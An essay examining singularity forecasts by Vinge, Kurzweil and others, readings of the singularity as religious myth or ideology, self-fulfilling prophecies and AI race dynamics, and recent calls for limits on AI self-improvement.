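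Vinge made a better forecast. It has a threshold, though he said only that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the forecast has four years left. He also wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Whether they did by 2023 depends on what counts as the means, since the laboratories already had the basic methods they use now but not the chips or the experience.

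Kurzweil made more specific claims, and several in his first chapter have come due.

| Claim in 2005 | Due | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supercomputers with the brain's computing power | about 2010 | reached in 2011, on his lower estimate |
| The same in a personal computer | about 2020 | missed by a factor of about 100 |
| Drugs that let people eat freely without gaining weight | about 2015 | missed |
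| Detailed understanding of every brain region | 2025 | missed |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | mid-2020s | arguably met, by another method |
| Computers pass the Turing test | end of 2029 | short versions passed |
| Devices that make almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | nothing close, three years left |

The weight-loss drugs approved from 2021 onward work mainly by reducing appetite, so they don't help people who keep eating as much as they like. Kurzweil was responding to James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure, who expected drugs that let people eat freely without gaining weight to arrive in fifty years. That puts Watson's date at 2053, which could still prove too early or too late.

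Brain science is furthest behind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not explain how a brain works.

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, and they took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil has publicly bet that by the end of 2029 a machine will pass a much harder version, in which each judge questions each candidate for two hours, and he looks likely to win.

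His claims about what software would do have held up best, and those that required changing human bodies or building physical things have held up worst. A merger of humans and machines depends on the second group.

Kurzweil's overall score depends on who grades his predictions. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in an earlier book, and judged 86 percent correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who devised the test of imagining alternative pasts, had volunteers grade predictions from the same book. They found somewhat under half of those for 2009 true or mostly true, and more than half of those for 2019 plainly false. Much of the disagreement is about adoption. If he predicted that most people would use a device, and the device exists but few people own one, a generous grader can call the prediction correct. The volunteers' grades deserve more trust than his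 own, though even a score under one half is respectable for such detailed predictions made a decade ahead.

Musk, whose record is shorter, predicted in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive by 2025, and moved the date to 2026 when it did not, as Electrek recounts. At Davos in January, he said that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as 2026 (Umeh, 2026, *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*). Because this claim is worded with "could" and "as early as", it would not be disproved if 2026 ended without such an AI.

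### What forecasters expect now

Surveys of experts give later dates than the laboratories do, but they go out of date quickly. In the largest, which AI Impacts ran in late 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the same question had produced a date of 2060. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked instead when all occupations could be fully automated, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same machines, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to the wording.

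A newer survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities put questions about the economy to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, reports that economists increasingly allow for extreme disruption but are far from certain it will happen. Asking all three groups is a good design because AI specialists know the technology but may overrate it, while economists have seen many inventions take decades to raise productivity.

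The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a much bolder scenario, "AI 2027", in April 2025. In it, machines take over the work of the best human AI researchers during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months.

The dates rest partly on estimates of how much AI speeds up research at a leading laboratory, which are hard to make well, and the group has since revised its dates. But the scenario is specific enough to test. Its two endings, one in which the laboratory slows down and one in which it races on, split only after machines have taken over the research. If the leading laboratory still depends on its best human researchers in January 2028, both versions will have been wrong.

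## What it means to call the singularity a myth

A failed forecast does not always end the belief behind it. If the "AI 2027" scenario fails, many singularitarians (people who expect a singularity and shape their lives or work around it) will probably choose a later date. Some critics think the dates never mattered much. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) compares Kurzweil's idea with science fiction and argues that to ask whether it is true is "to mistake the nature of prophecy", because a prophecy mainly reveals what its author thinks human beings are. This view is too lenient on Kurzweil. He published dates and graded himself on them, so he plainly wanted people to ask whether he was right.

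### Three accusations in one word

People who call the singularity a myth may simply mean that it is false. *In the Year 9595* (Shermer, 2012) predicts that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". Scholars of religion usually mean that the story gives believers meaning and a place in history, whether or not it is true. Political critics often mean that it is an ideology, a set of ideas that serves someone's interests by making their power look natural or necessary.

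These accusations have little to do with one another, because a belief can give people hope or make money for others and still be true. For example, a patient's belief in a new cancer drug may give her hope, and the company that sells it profits from that belief, but the drug may still work. Finding out whether it does requires a clinical trial, because interviewing the patient or auditing the company would not test the drug.

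### Destiny in Kurzweil's own words

Kurzweil's own writing makes it easy to read the singularity as a religious idea. In his 2005 book, he wrote that it would let people "transcend these limitations of our biological bodies and brains" and that "our mortality will be in our own hands". In a dialogue with Bill Gates in the same book, he calls for a new religion, and when Gates asks whether it has a God, he answers, "Not yet, but there will be." He expects intelligence to spread afterwards until it fills the cosmos, which he calls "the destiny of the universe". *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) compares that passage with popular Christian books about the end of the world.

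Kurzweil also has a personal stake in the story. His father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and hopes an AI will one day combine them with DNA from the grave and other people's memories to re-create his father, saying "I will be able to talk to this re-creation".

The book openly makes claims about the destiny of the universe alongside claims about the price of computing, and the two kinds need different treatment. Bess argues that nobody could ever verify or refute the idea that history is heading for a goal, because that would require seeing the whole of history from outside it. That is right about the destiny of the universe, but it does not apply to the number of calculations that a dollar buys.

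### From Adam to the Omega Point

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble tried to show how old such hopes are, using what monks, natural philosophers and engineers had written over roughly a thousand years. In the ninth century, some Christian scholars began to treat the practical crafts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. Noble traces that hope through Francis Bacon to the people who built nuclear weapons, spacecraft and thinking machines. His sources show that this way of talking survived, but they are weaker evidence of how many engineers it motivated, because ordinary working engineers wrote little about it.

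The idea that history speeds up is also old. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, finds it in eighteenth-century theories of progress and, before them, in the Christian expectation that events would quicken as the end of the world approached. Krüger also quotes Edward Gibbon on progress that was "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity", and presents this as a prediction. But Gibbon was describing the past, and the same sentence says that ages of ascent had ended in "a moment of rapid downfall".

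The closest forerunner of Kurzweil's version is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist. In 1949 he proposed that a worldwide network of machines would let human minds merge, and that the merged mind would grow until it reached the "Omega Point", where it would break out of time and space and join the divine. In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn (2017) describes reading Kurzweil after losing her Christian faith and then discovering where such ideas had come from. She traces them back to the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted people to raise the dead by "knowledge and common labour" instead of waiting for a miracle. Mockingbird's *Transhumanism* (2017) quotes her finding that the word "transhuman" also has a religious origin. It first appeared in an 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, at the moment when Dante's body changes on its way into heaven.

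The New York Review of Books finds nothing in Kurzweil's work to suggest that he knew Teilhard's. But Teilhard's ideas could plausibly have reached him through the physicist Frank Tipler, who openly borrowed the Omega Point, identified it with God, and predicted that life would fill the universe before reaching it. Krüger thinks that Kurzweil took his idea of an intelligent universe from Tipler.

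If so, the last of Kurzweil's six epochs has a theological ancestor, but that doesn't make the epoch any less likely. Kepler was looking for God's plan when he worked out how planets move, and astronomers still use his laws.

### The last frontier

Krüger's other theme is the American frontier. The Puritans of Massachusetts saw the frontier as the border between a moral world and a wilderness, and in the 1840s politicians called it the "manifest destiny" of the United States to carry that border west. When the land ran out, people applied the image to science and space. Vannevar Bush, who advised President Roosevelt, called his 1945 report on research policy *Science, the Endless Frontier*. *Star Trek* used the image for space, and in the 1979 film *The Black Hole* the heroes fly through the hole, pass a vision of hell and follow an angel into the light.

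On this reading, the event horizon is a frontier that people cannot cross as they are, but machines can cross it and take people with them. The reading probably explains why a term from physics caught on with the public when the clearer "intelligence explosion" did not. It explains much less about why anyone expects a singularity to happen. Krüger treats it as significant that 2045 falls exactly a century after Bush's report, but Kurzweil's calculation would have given 2041 or 2052 with slightly different inputs.

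Krüger writes that the article does not judge whether a singularity is feasible, but it concludes that the singularity is "a cultural rather than a technological idea". The films and speeches it examines can show that the idea is cultural, but they can't rule out that it is also technological.

### What believers say

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has studied at length what the singularity story does for people. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four things the two groups of texts share. In both, the world is divided (for Moravec, into valuable minds and failing bodies), people feel trapped in the worse half, a new world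 will end the division, and people will enter it in purified form, as software or as glorified bodies.

The parallels are real, but they vary from text to text. Good's 1965 argument describes machines designing better machines and doesn't involve people leaving their bodies. We can therefore learn a good deal about merging and uploading from Geraci's comparison, but very little about the intelligence explosion.

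For his book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. Many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told him that they had never discussed Moravec's claims or Kurzweil's. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, by contrast, had claimed that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture (when, in some Protestant belief, Christ takes his followers up into the sky) were in evangelical bookstores. Of the robot hobbyists who answered Geraci's survey, 30 percent had read at least one of the books, though they did not necessarily believe what they read. Geraci recalls in *Engineering Prophecies* that he also wrote to Moravec, who replied that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it.

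Geraci uses Japan as a comparison. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Neither the rituals nor Mori's claim involved escaping the body or waiting for the end of an age. Geraci concludes that a society's religious background shapes what it expects from robots. That seems likely, but the Japanese examples concern factory robots and the American ones concern superintelligence, so some of the difference may come from the machines.

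Geraci calls the movement an "authentic fake", a term he takes from the historian of religions David Chidester for a fraudulent practice that still serves real religious functions, such as giving people a community and a purpose. "Authentic" is well supported, but "fraudulent" goes too far because Geraci sets aside whether the forecasts are accurate, and a forecast that came true would hardly be a fraud.

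O'Gieblyn gives the best first-hand account. At Bible school she learned that history passes through stages, that she was living in the second-to-last, and that Christ's return would then change life beyond comprehension. In the extract published by RealClearReligion (2017), she writes that after losing her faith she mourned this story more than she mourned God. Without it, "days seemed to unravel and circle back on themselves." Kurzweil's epochs restored her sense that time had an order. Her account is clear evidence that the singularity can work as a myth, though it comes from one unusually reflective reader.

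The anthropologist Abou Farman spent years among Americans who hope to live indefinitely. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he attributes their hopes to secular thought rather than Christianity. People who think this way, in his account, learn both that death is final and that science should keep pushing it back. Some believers don't mind the religious reading. In *Il culto della singolarità* ("The Cult of the Singularity", 2018), the sociologist Riccardo Campa, a founder of the Italian transhumanist association, places the singularity among a series of attempts to found a new religion compatible with science.

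### Whose interests the story serves

The best-known critique of the singularity as ideology comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group singularitarianism with six related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. They trace the ideas, members and donors these movements share, and argue that the movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and motivate the race to build artificial general intelligence. They also argue that the promise of utopia distracts from the people this race already harms, such as badly paid data workers.

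Some of transhumanism's links to eugenics are documented. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist, as Mockingbird notes. But a movement's origins are weak evidence about what people believe now. Modern statistics also grew up among eugenicists, and researchers still use its methods. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on transhumanism's origins. Engineers test a tool against its stated purpose, and a machine meant for every purpose can't be tested that way.

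Syed Mustafa Ali makes a related complaint, arguing that Geraci's work leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism. That history matters because the settlers' story of destiny on the frontier made the removal of the people already living there look like progress, so anyone who hears a new story of destiny can reasonably ask who might be displaced.

The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, goes further and claims that people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem, because both make the technology look all-powerful. He is partly right, since calling a product dangerous also makes it sound impressive. But if warnings and promises both count as advertising, almost any forecast of powerful AI would too. Some of those who give the warnings also want governments to halt the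 work altogether, and AI companies would then lose most of their business.

Self-interest explains the spread of the idea much better than its origin. People were already arguing for a singularity on mailing lists in the 1990s, when hardly anyone could make money from it and there were few investors to impress. By 2026, a founder who announced one could expect worldwide attention. The size of today's audience is therefore little evidence of how strong the arguments are.

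### Belief without proof

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues on philosophical grounds that belief in the singularity is a kind of religious faith. It considers claims that are "weighty and unseen", meaning claims that something momentous exists or will happen, though nobody has yet observed it. It allows three attitudes to such claims. A rationalist wants a proof or a good deductive argument, an empiricist wants to perceive the thing directly, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. Nobody has proved that a singularity will come within a century, and nobody has seen one, so the paper concludes that those who believe in it must be fideists.

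A geologist who expects a major earthquake in California this century fails the same tests. She can't deduce the earthquake from axioms or perceive it before it happens. She counts past earthquakes, measures the strain in the rock and estimates a probability. Her forecast might satisfy the framework's weaker form of rationalism, which requires only an "evident" argument. But a singularitarian with good data might satisfy it too, and the dispute would again be about how good the data are. Vinge similarly replied that pure proof is of little use outside mathematics, so planners should write out several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

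In 2011, any sharp toddler could make "a mockery" of a machine that tried to hold a conversation, and the paper also counts this as evidence against the singularity. This was a fair point then, but machines have since passed short versions of the Turing test. Their success should be some evidence for a singularity if their earlier failure was evidence against one.

### An argument that explains the belief away

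Many critics hint at a more careful argument without writing it down. It tries to explain why people believe in the singularity in a way that has nothing to do with whether it is coming:

1. The singularity story has the form of a millenarian prophecy.
2. Believers are more confident than their evidence allows.
3. The comfort or drama of the story explains the extra confidence.
4. So their confidence is not evidence that a singularity is coming.

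Calling the singularity a myth would only give an outsider a reason to ignore how sure the believers sound. It would not make a singularity less likely than the measurements suggest.

The first premise requires a definition of "millenarian". The historian Norman Cohn, who studied medieval sects in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), used the word for movements that expect a salvation with five features, listed in the first five rows of the table. The table shows how they apply to Kurzweil, to a warning of nuclear war, and to Hal Lindsey, whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) is Cole-Turner's main Christian example.

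| Feature | Lindsey | Kurzweil | Warning of nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comes to a whole group | believers in Christ | everyone who wants it | everyone |
| Happens on Earth | yes, for a thousand years | yes, then in the whole universe | yes |
| Soon and sudden | by about 1988 | 2045, on a smooth curve | any day, within hours |
| Transforms everything | yes | yes | yes |
| Needs a supernatural power | yes | no | no |
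| Saves those it reaches | yes | yes | no |

Kurzweil matches most of the pattern. Cole-Turner adds that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expect the change within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Kurzweil's book even has a counterpart to the Rapture, since he speculates that advanced civilizations might leave this universe for one they had made. A warning of nuclear war matches nearly as well, apart from the happy ending, and in October 1962 such a warning accurately described the danger.

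Resemblance could still matter as a track record. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sets fears about AI beside a list of dates on which the world was supposed to end. All those prophets were wrong, which is a good reason to ignore the next person who finds a date in scripture. It is a poorer guide to forecasts with a mechanism that people can examine. (A list of failed doomsdays also has a built-in bias, because nobody would be left to add the successful one.)

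The second premise is true of some believers. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 even though the price of computing has fallen far more slowly than his formula predicted, and several of the leaders who announced a singularity in 2026 never said what would count as one. The premise is much less true of the AI researchers who gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, since that estimate reflects considerable doubt.

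The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the hardest to test. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT reported that nearly all the futurists she had looked at expected technology to conquer death just in time for them, when they were around 70. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later gathered 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a usable date. The most common forecast put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of who made it or when, and experts did no better than amateurs. But they found no sign that people placed it near the end of their own lives. Krüger cites both studies but omits that last result. The two findings could both be right, because Maes asked about immortality and Armstrong and Sotala about AI.

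The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, an age that few men reach, but only 81 in 2029, when he expects medicine to start adding more than a year to people's lives for every year that passes. He also said in 2009 that technology would return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. His forecasts have been worst where he has most to gain, which fits the third premise. But his forecasts about desktop factories, which would not save his life, have been almost as bad, so he may just underestimate how hard it is to change physical things. Krüger reports that Moravec, who was born in the same year as Kurzweil, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky both became more cautious as they aged and moved their forecasts for superhuman AI to 2050 or later. Minsky was in his eighties by then, so a desire for comfort should have led him to predict an earlier date.

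Yudkowsky's case comes closer to a natural experiment, because he kept believing in an intelligence explosion after the idea stopped being comforting. Around 2000 he wrote a set of principles that sharply separated the singularity from religion. In the same principles he wrote that the singularity offered "the true Utopia" and that he was working to "save everyone". He later concluded that superintelligence would most likely kill everyone.

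A critic can answer that the drama also remained, because living just before the end of the world makes someone as important as living just before paradise. Beth Singler, whose work Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that anxiety lies beneath both the hope and the despair. That may be true, but if comfort explains the optimists and drama explains the pessimists, the premise would fit any believer, and no interview could count against it. Some critics turn to a psychological theory that reminders of death make people hold more strongly to their worldview. When 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, they found no effect.

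Kurzweil replies that he did not come to the subject in search of a faith. He writes that he began tracking technology because an inventor has to finish a product when the parts and the market are ready for it, and that his larger theory grew out of this work. He therefore says that being a singularitarian is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". *Machines of Loving Grace* gives his father's death as the original motive. Both accounts could be true, and people are poor judges of their own motives.

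Eden objects to the whole approach, because labels such as "rapture of the nerds" make a debate look illegitimate without answering anyone's argument. This is a fair complaint about manners, but the stronger reply is that the approach applies to sceptics too. It is also comforting to think that the world will go on much as before, that no machine will ever match us, and that people who say otherwise are cranks. If comfort discredits the believer's confidence, it also discredits the sceptic's, and an outsider has only the original data to go on.

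### One date from scripture and one from a graph

Suppose a preacher and an engineer both announce that the world will change beyond recognition in 2045. The preacher got the date from the Book of Daniel and the engineer from extrapolating the trend in computing prices, but they are equally certain of it and equally comforted by it.

Suppose an engineer and a preacher both predict that a great change will come in 2045. She bases her date on the falling price of chips, and he bases his on the Book of Daniel. If chips stop getting cheaper in 2030, she will move her date to 2070 and he will keep his. Her forecast deserves some weight because it responds to evidence, while his deserves none. If the change does come in 2045, he will have been right by luck. The engineer may have taken up the subject because she misses her father, but her grief doesn't affect the result of her calculation.

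But suppose she hears about the chips and still says 2045. Her date then no longer comes from the graph, and she is doing the same thing as the preacher.

The actual cases of Lindsey and Kurzweil are less clear-cut. Lindsey used scripture, but he tied it to an observable event, the founding of Israel in 1948, and argued that the end should follow within about forty years. Anyone could see by 1988 that it had not, so his forecast was more testable than many from Silicon Valley. Kurzweil has measurements, but he has not changed his date since 2005. He could argue that slower hardware progress and faster software progress have cancelled out, and he may be right, but it would be quite a coincidence for them to cancel out to the exact year.

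### A true story can still be a myth

Whether an event happens is a separate question from whether people live by the story of it, and history includes examples of all four combinations of answers.

| | People live by the story | Hardly anyone lives by it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The event happened** | the expansion of the United States to the Pacific | synthetic fertilizer |
| **The event did not happen** | Christ's return to Bedford, England | a ceiling on internet use |

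Synthetic fertilizer feeds roughly half the people alive, which makes it one of the largest changes in human history, yet almost nobody finds a purpose in it. Modis forecast a ceiling on internet use, and no one's life was ruined when the forecast proved wrong.

The Panacea Society shows how much a myth can influence people even when the event it predicts never happens. Geraci and Robinson describe how Mabel Barltrop of Bedford became the society's prophet in 1919 as "Octavia", the daughter of God. Her followers, mostly wealthy single women and widows, bought houses nearby because they believed that the Garden of Eden had been there. They posted squares of linen carrying Octavia's breath to thousands of people around the world as a cure for all ills, and asked only for a report in return. The last member died in 2012, still waiting. The society's money now funds local charity and a research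 centre, which held a conference on AI and the apocalypse in 2018.

In the remaining cell the story and the event are both real. In 1845 the journalist John O'Sullivan wrote that it was the "manifest destiny" of Americans to spread across the continent. The phrase gave settlers an identity and a purpose, and people used it to excuse a great deal of killing. By 1848 the United States had reached the Pacific.

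The singularity already belongs in the left-hand column, at least for readers like O'Gieblyn, but the rest of its row is still blank. O'Sullivan's essay suggests that the language of a forecast gives little help in filling it in. He also expected Canada to join the United States, which it never did, and he forecast 250 to 300 million Americans by 1945, roughly the result if the population had kept doubling every 25 years or so. The real figure was about 140 million. His essay made these two failed forecasts in the same tone as the one that came true, and it presented all three as destiny.

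## How belief in a singularity changes what happens

Manifest destiny came true partly because people believed in it. Families who expected the United States to reach the Pacific had a reason to move west, and each family that moved made that outcome a little more likely. Belief in a singularity could work similarly because a singularity, unlike an eclipse, would happen only if people built it.

### Prophecies that fulfill or defeat themselves

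The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagined a healthy bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because it can't repay everyone at once. Those who spread the rumor can then cite the failure as proof that they were right from the start. Predictions about nature don't have this effect, since Halley's comet keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers expect.

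Merton also mentioned the opposite case, in which a prophecy fails because it changes people's behavior. Forecasts of overpopulation may be an example. The Chinese missile scientist Song Jian used population projections to argue for the one-child policy, which began in 1980. But the average number of children per woman in China had already fallen from about six to fewer than three during the 1970s, so the forecast can't have caused most of the decline.

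Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests whether a belief is self-fulfilling by imagining a different belief with everything else unchanged. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, and the pupil does well. The belief helped to cause her success if she would have done worse under a teacher who thought her mediocre. Otherwise, it only tracked her ability. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they all know this, so it is a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

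### Competition and the claim of inevitability

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the danger and feared it. He thought automation gave such an economic and military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also thought competition would weaken safety rules, because a machine under strict rules would be less able than one without them. Yet he insisted that "we are the initiators", and compared people to someone about to start an avalanche, who can still nudge it but may not know which nudge is right.

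His argument depends on how large the advantage is. Bans on human cloning have apparently held for almost thirty years, but cloning people doesn't give a country an advantage over its rivals.

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, call Vinge's mechanism a "competition explosion" in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They sort people who argue about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at many different tasks) into two camps. Transformationalists expect it to change society profoundly, and skeptics doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

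| | Strong form | Weak form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformationalists | the change is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman) | the change is likely but not certain (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | forecasts are possible, but growth will level off (Modis) |

The camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether a machine can be intelligent, and whether people could tell if it were. The philosopher John Searle thought that intelligence might depend on biology. The second is how much history a forecaster should use and how far ahead to look. Kurzweil starts with the Big Bang, while Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. The third is whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. If they do, a singularity follows. If they grow at the same pace, progress continues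 at a steady rate, and if bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates.

Fisher and Severini mainly argue that the two camps disagree about philosophy and history rather than technical facts, and that science cannot settle any of the three questions. The claim about science seems too strong for the last question, which closely resembles asking whether r is above 1. Researchers can estimate r, though so far they do it badly. The question about real intelligence also matters less than it appears to, because a laboratory can use a machine that does useful research to win a race, whether or not Searle would call the machine intelligent.

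They have a better point about how confidence spreads. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than Kurzweil's curves. But only 31 percent of those invited to the main survey answered, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences its creators ran. People who already took the idea seriously were more likely to be asked and to reply, so the survey may have made the singularitarians' belief look like neutral evidence.

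In their conclusion, Fisher and Severini add that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. They infer this from Vinge's argument. They don't show that any company or government would have acted differently if it had believed otherwise.

### Two laboratories and one prize

A simple example shows how much belief could matter. Suppose two laboratories are each deciding whether to spend 10 on a race to build a machine worth 100 to whoever builds it first. If the machine is possible, a laboratory that races alone will win, and if both race, each has an even chance. Let p be the probability that the laboratories assign to the machine being possible.

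Against a rival that races, a laboratory can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100\,p - 10 = 50p - 10$$

from racing and nothing from staying out. It therefore races if p is above 20 percent. If the rival stays out, racing is worth 100p − 10, and the threshold falls to 10 percent. So with p at 5 percent nobody races, with p at 15 percent one laboratory does, and with p at 25 percent both do. A modest change of opinion can create a whole industry.

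In this version a rival makes racing less attractive, the reverse of what Vinge feared. His argument holds only if the loser is harmed. Suppose the winner also destroys 100 of the loser's existing business. A laboratory that stays out while its rival races expects to lose 100p. If it races too, it is as likely to gain 100 as to lose 100, so it expects to lose only the 10 that racing costs. Each laboratory therefore races if p is above 10 percent, whatever the other does. Both then expect to lose 10, and would have been better off if neither had raced.

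Similar reasoning appears in the early history of OpenAI. In a May 2015 email, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December.

Belief can cause a bank run, but it cannot make an impossible machine possible. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. American and British officials feared losing the lead, so the United States spent about a billion dollars on its own program and Britain committed £350 million. The belief that a thinking machine was within reach led governments to fund this work, which produced some useful research, but nobody built one.

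Skepticism can fulfill itself more easily than belief can. If every laboratory puts the probability of a singularity at 5 percent, nobody tries to bring one about, and the skeptics appear to have been right.

### Moore's law as a shared timetable

Expectations can also help companies coordinate. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software, which separate companies make and must start developing years ahead. A company has no customers yet if it is ready two years early, and loses them if it is two years late. When the companies expect the new chips by the same date, they can all aim for it.

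In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s until 2016, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that used Moore's law to set dates for what its suppliers had to achieve. Moore came to describe the law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Within the industry, at least, this makes the law closer to a convention like driving on the left, which people follow because others do.

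Kurzweil discusses this explanation in *The Singularity Is Near* and accepts that the roadmap is a good example of it. He replies that the same kind of growth appears in technologies for which nobody had announced a trend, and that the price of computing was falling long before 1965. This is a good answer to the claim that belief in Moore's law caused all the progress, but it doesn't rule out that belief made progress faster. By Kurzweil's own account, the price of computing halved about every three years around 1900, every two years around 1950 and every year around 2000, so progress was faster after 1965, and the roadmaps may explain some of the increase.

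The growth in chip research also suggests that expectations helped sustain Moore's law. Companies would hardly have increased their research eighteen-fold to keep up with the law unless they expected their rivals to keep up too.

A timetable works only while it is physically possible to meet. Around 2000, Intel expected to sell processors running at 10 gigahertz by about 2011. It had the money and planned for it, but the chips overheated, and speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz. Engineers kept adding transistors and used them in other ways.

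Fisher and Severini note that Altman wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything". If the law held for chips partly because hundreds of companies followed the same published roadmap, there is less reason to expect it to hold elsewhere, because no such roadmap covers everything.

### Money, careers and institutions

In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University at a NASA research center in California. It has never been an accredited university. It mostly sold courses and conferences about fast-changing technology to executives and founders, and probably did more to popularize the term "singularity" than to advance AI.

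The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was smaller but had more effect. At its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, two founders of DeepMind met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010. His fund became one of the company's first backers, at a time when few other investors would have paid for research into human-level AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, fear of Google helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the field, partly to tease Yudkowsky, who wanted to stop it.

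The belief also drew people into the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he started as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014, when he became convinced that it would eventually be the best way to find treatments. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Anthropic has since recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom, Amodei says, came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. This is a company's account of its own good influence, but Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

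Investment can also make a belief look true for a while. In the 1920 scheme that Biggs uses as an example, Charles Ponzi promised investors a 50 percent return in 45 days and paid the early ones with money from the later ones. Each payment seemed to prove that the business was sound. AI laboratories resemble this scheme in one respect, because confident investors fund the larger model that impresses the next investors. Unlike Ponzi, who hardly invested in anything, a laboratory buys chips and ends up with a model that people can use, though investors may still have paid far too much for it.

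### Calls for limits

Someone who expects a runaway may try to prevent it. In July, Sam Altman said we were already in the singularity. In an interview that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on December 6, he said we were on the eve of it. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for "common limits" on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying he isn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found this conclusion hard to accept. He didn't think the limits had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too.

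A week earlier, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* had proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would need safeguards before each step up in capability. Such a limit is hard to enforce because there is no agreed scale for how much smarter than people a machine is.

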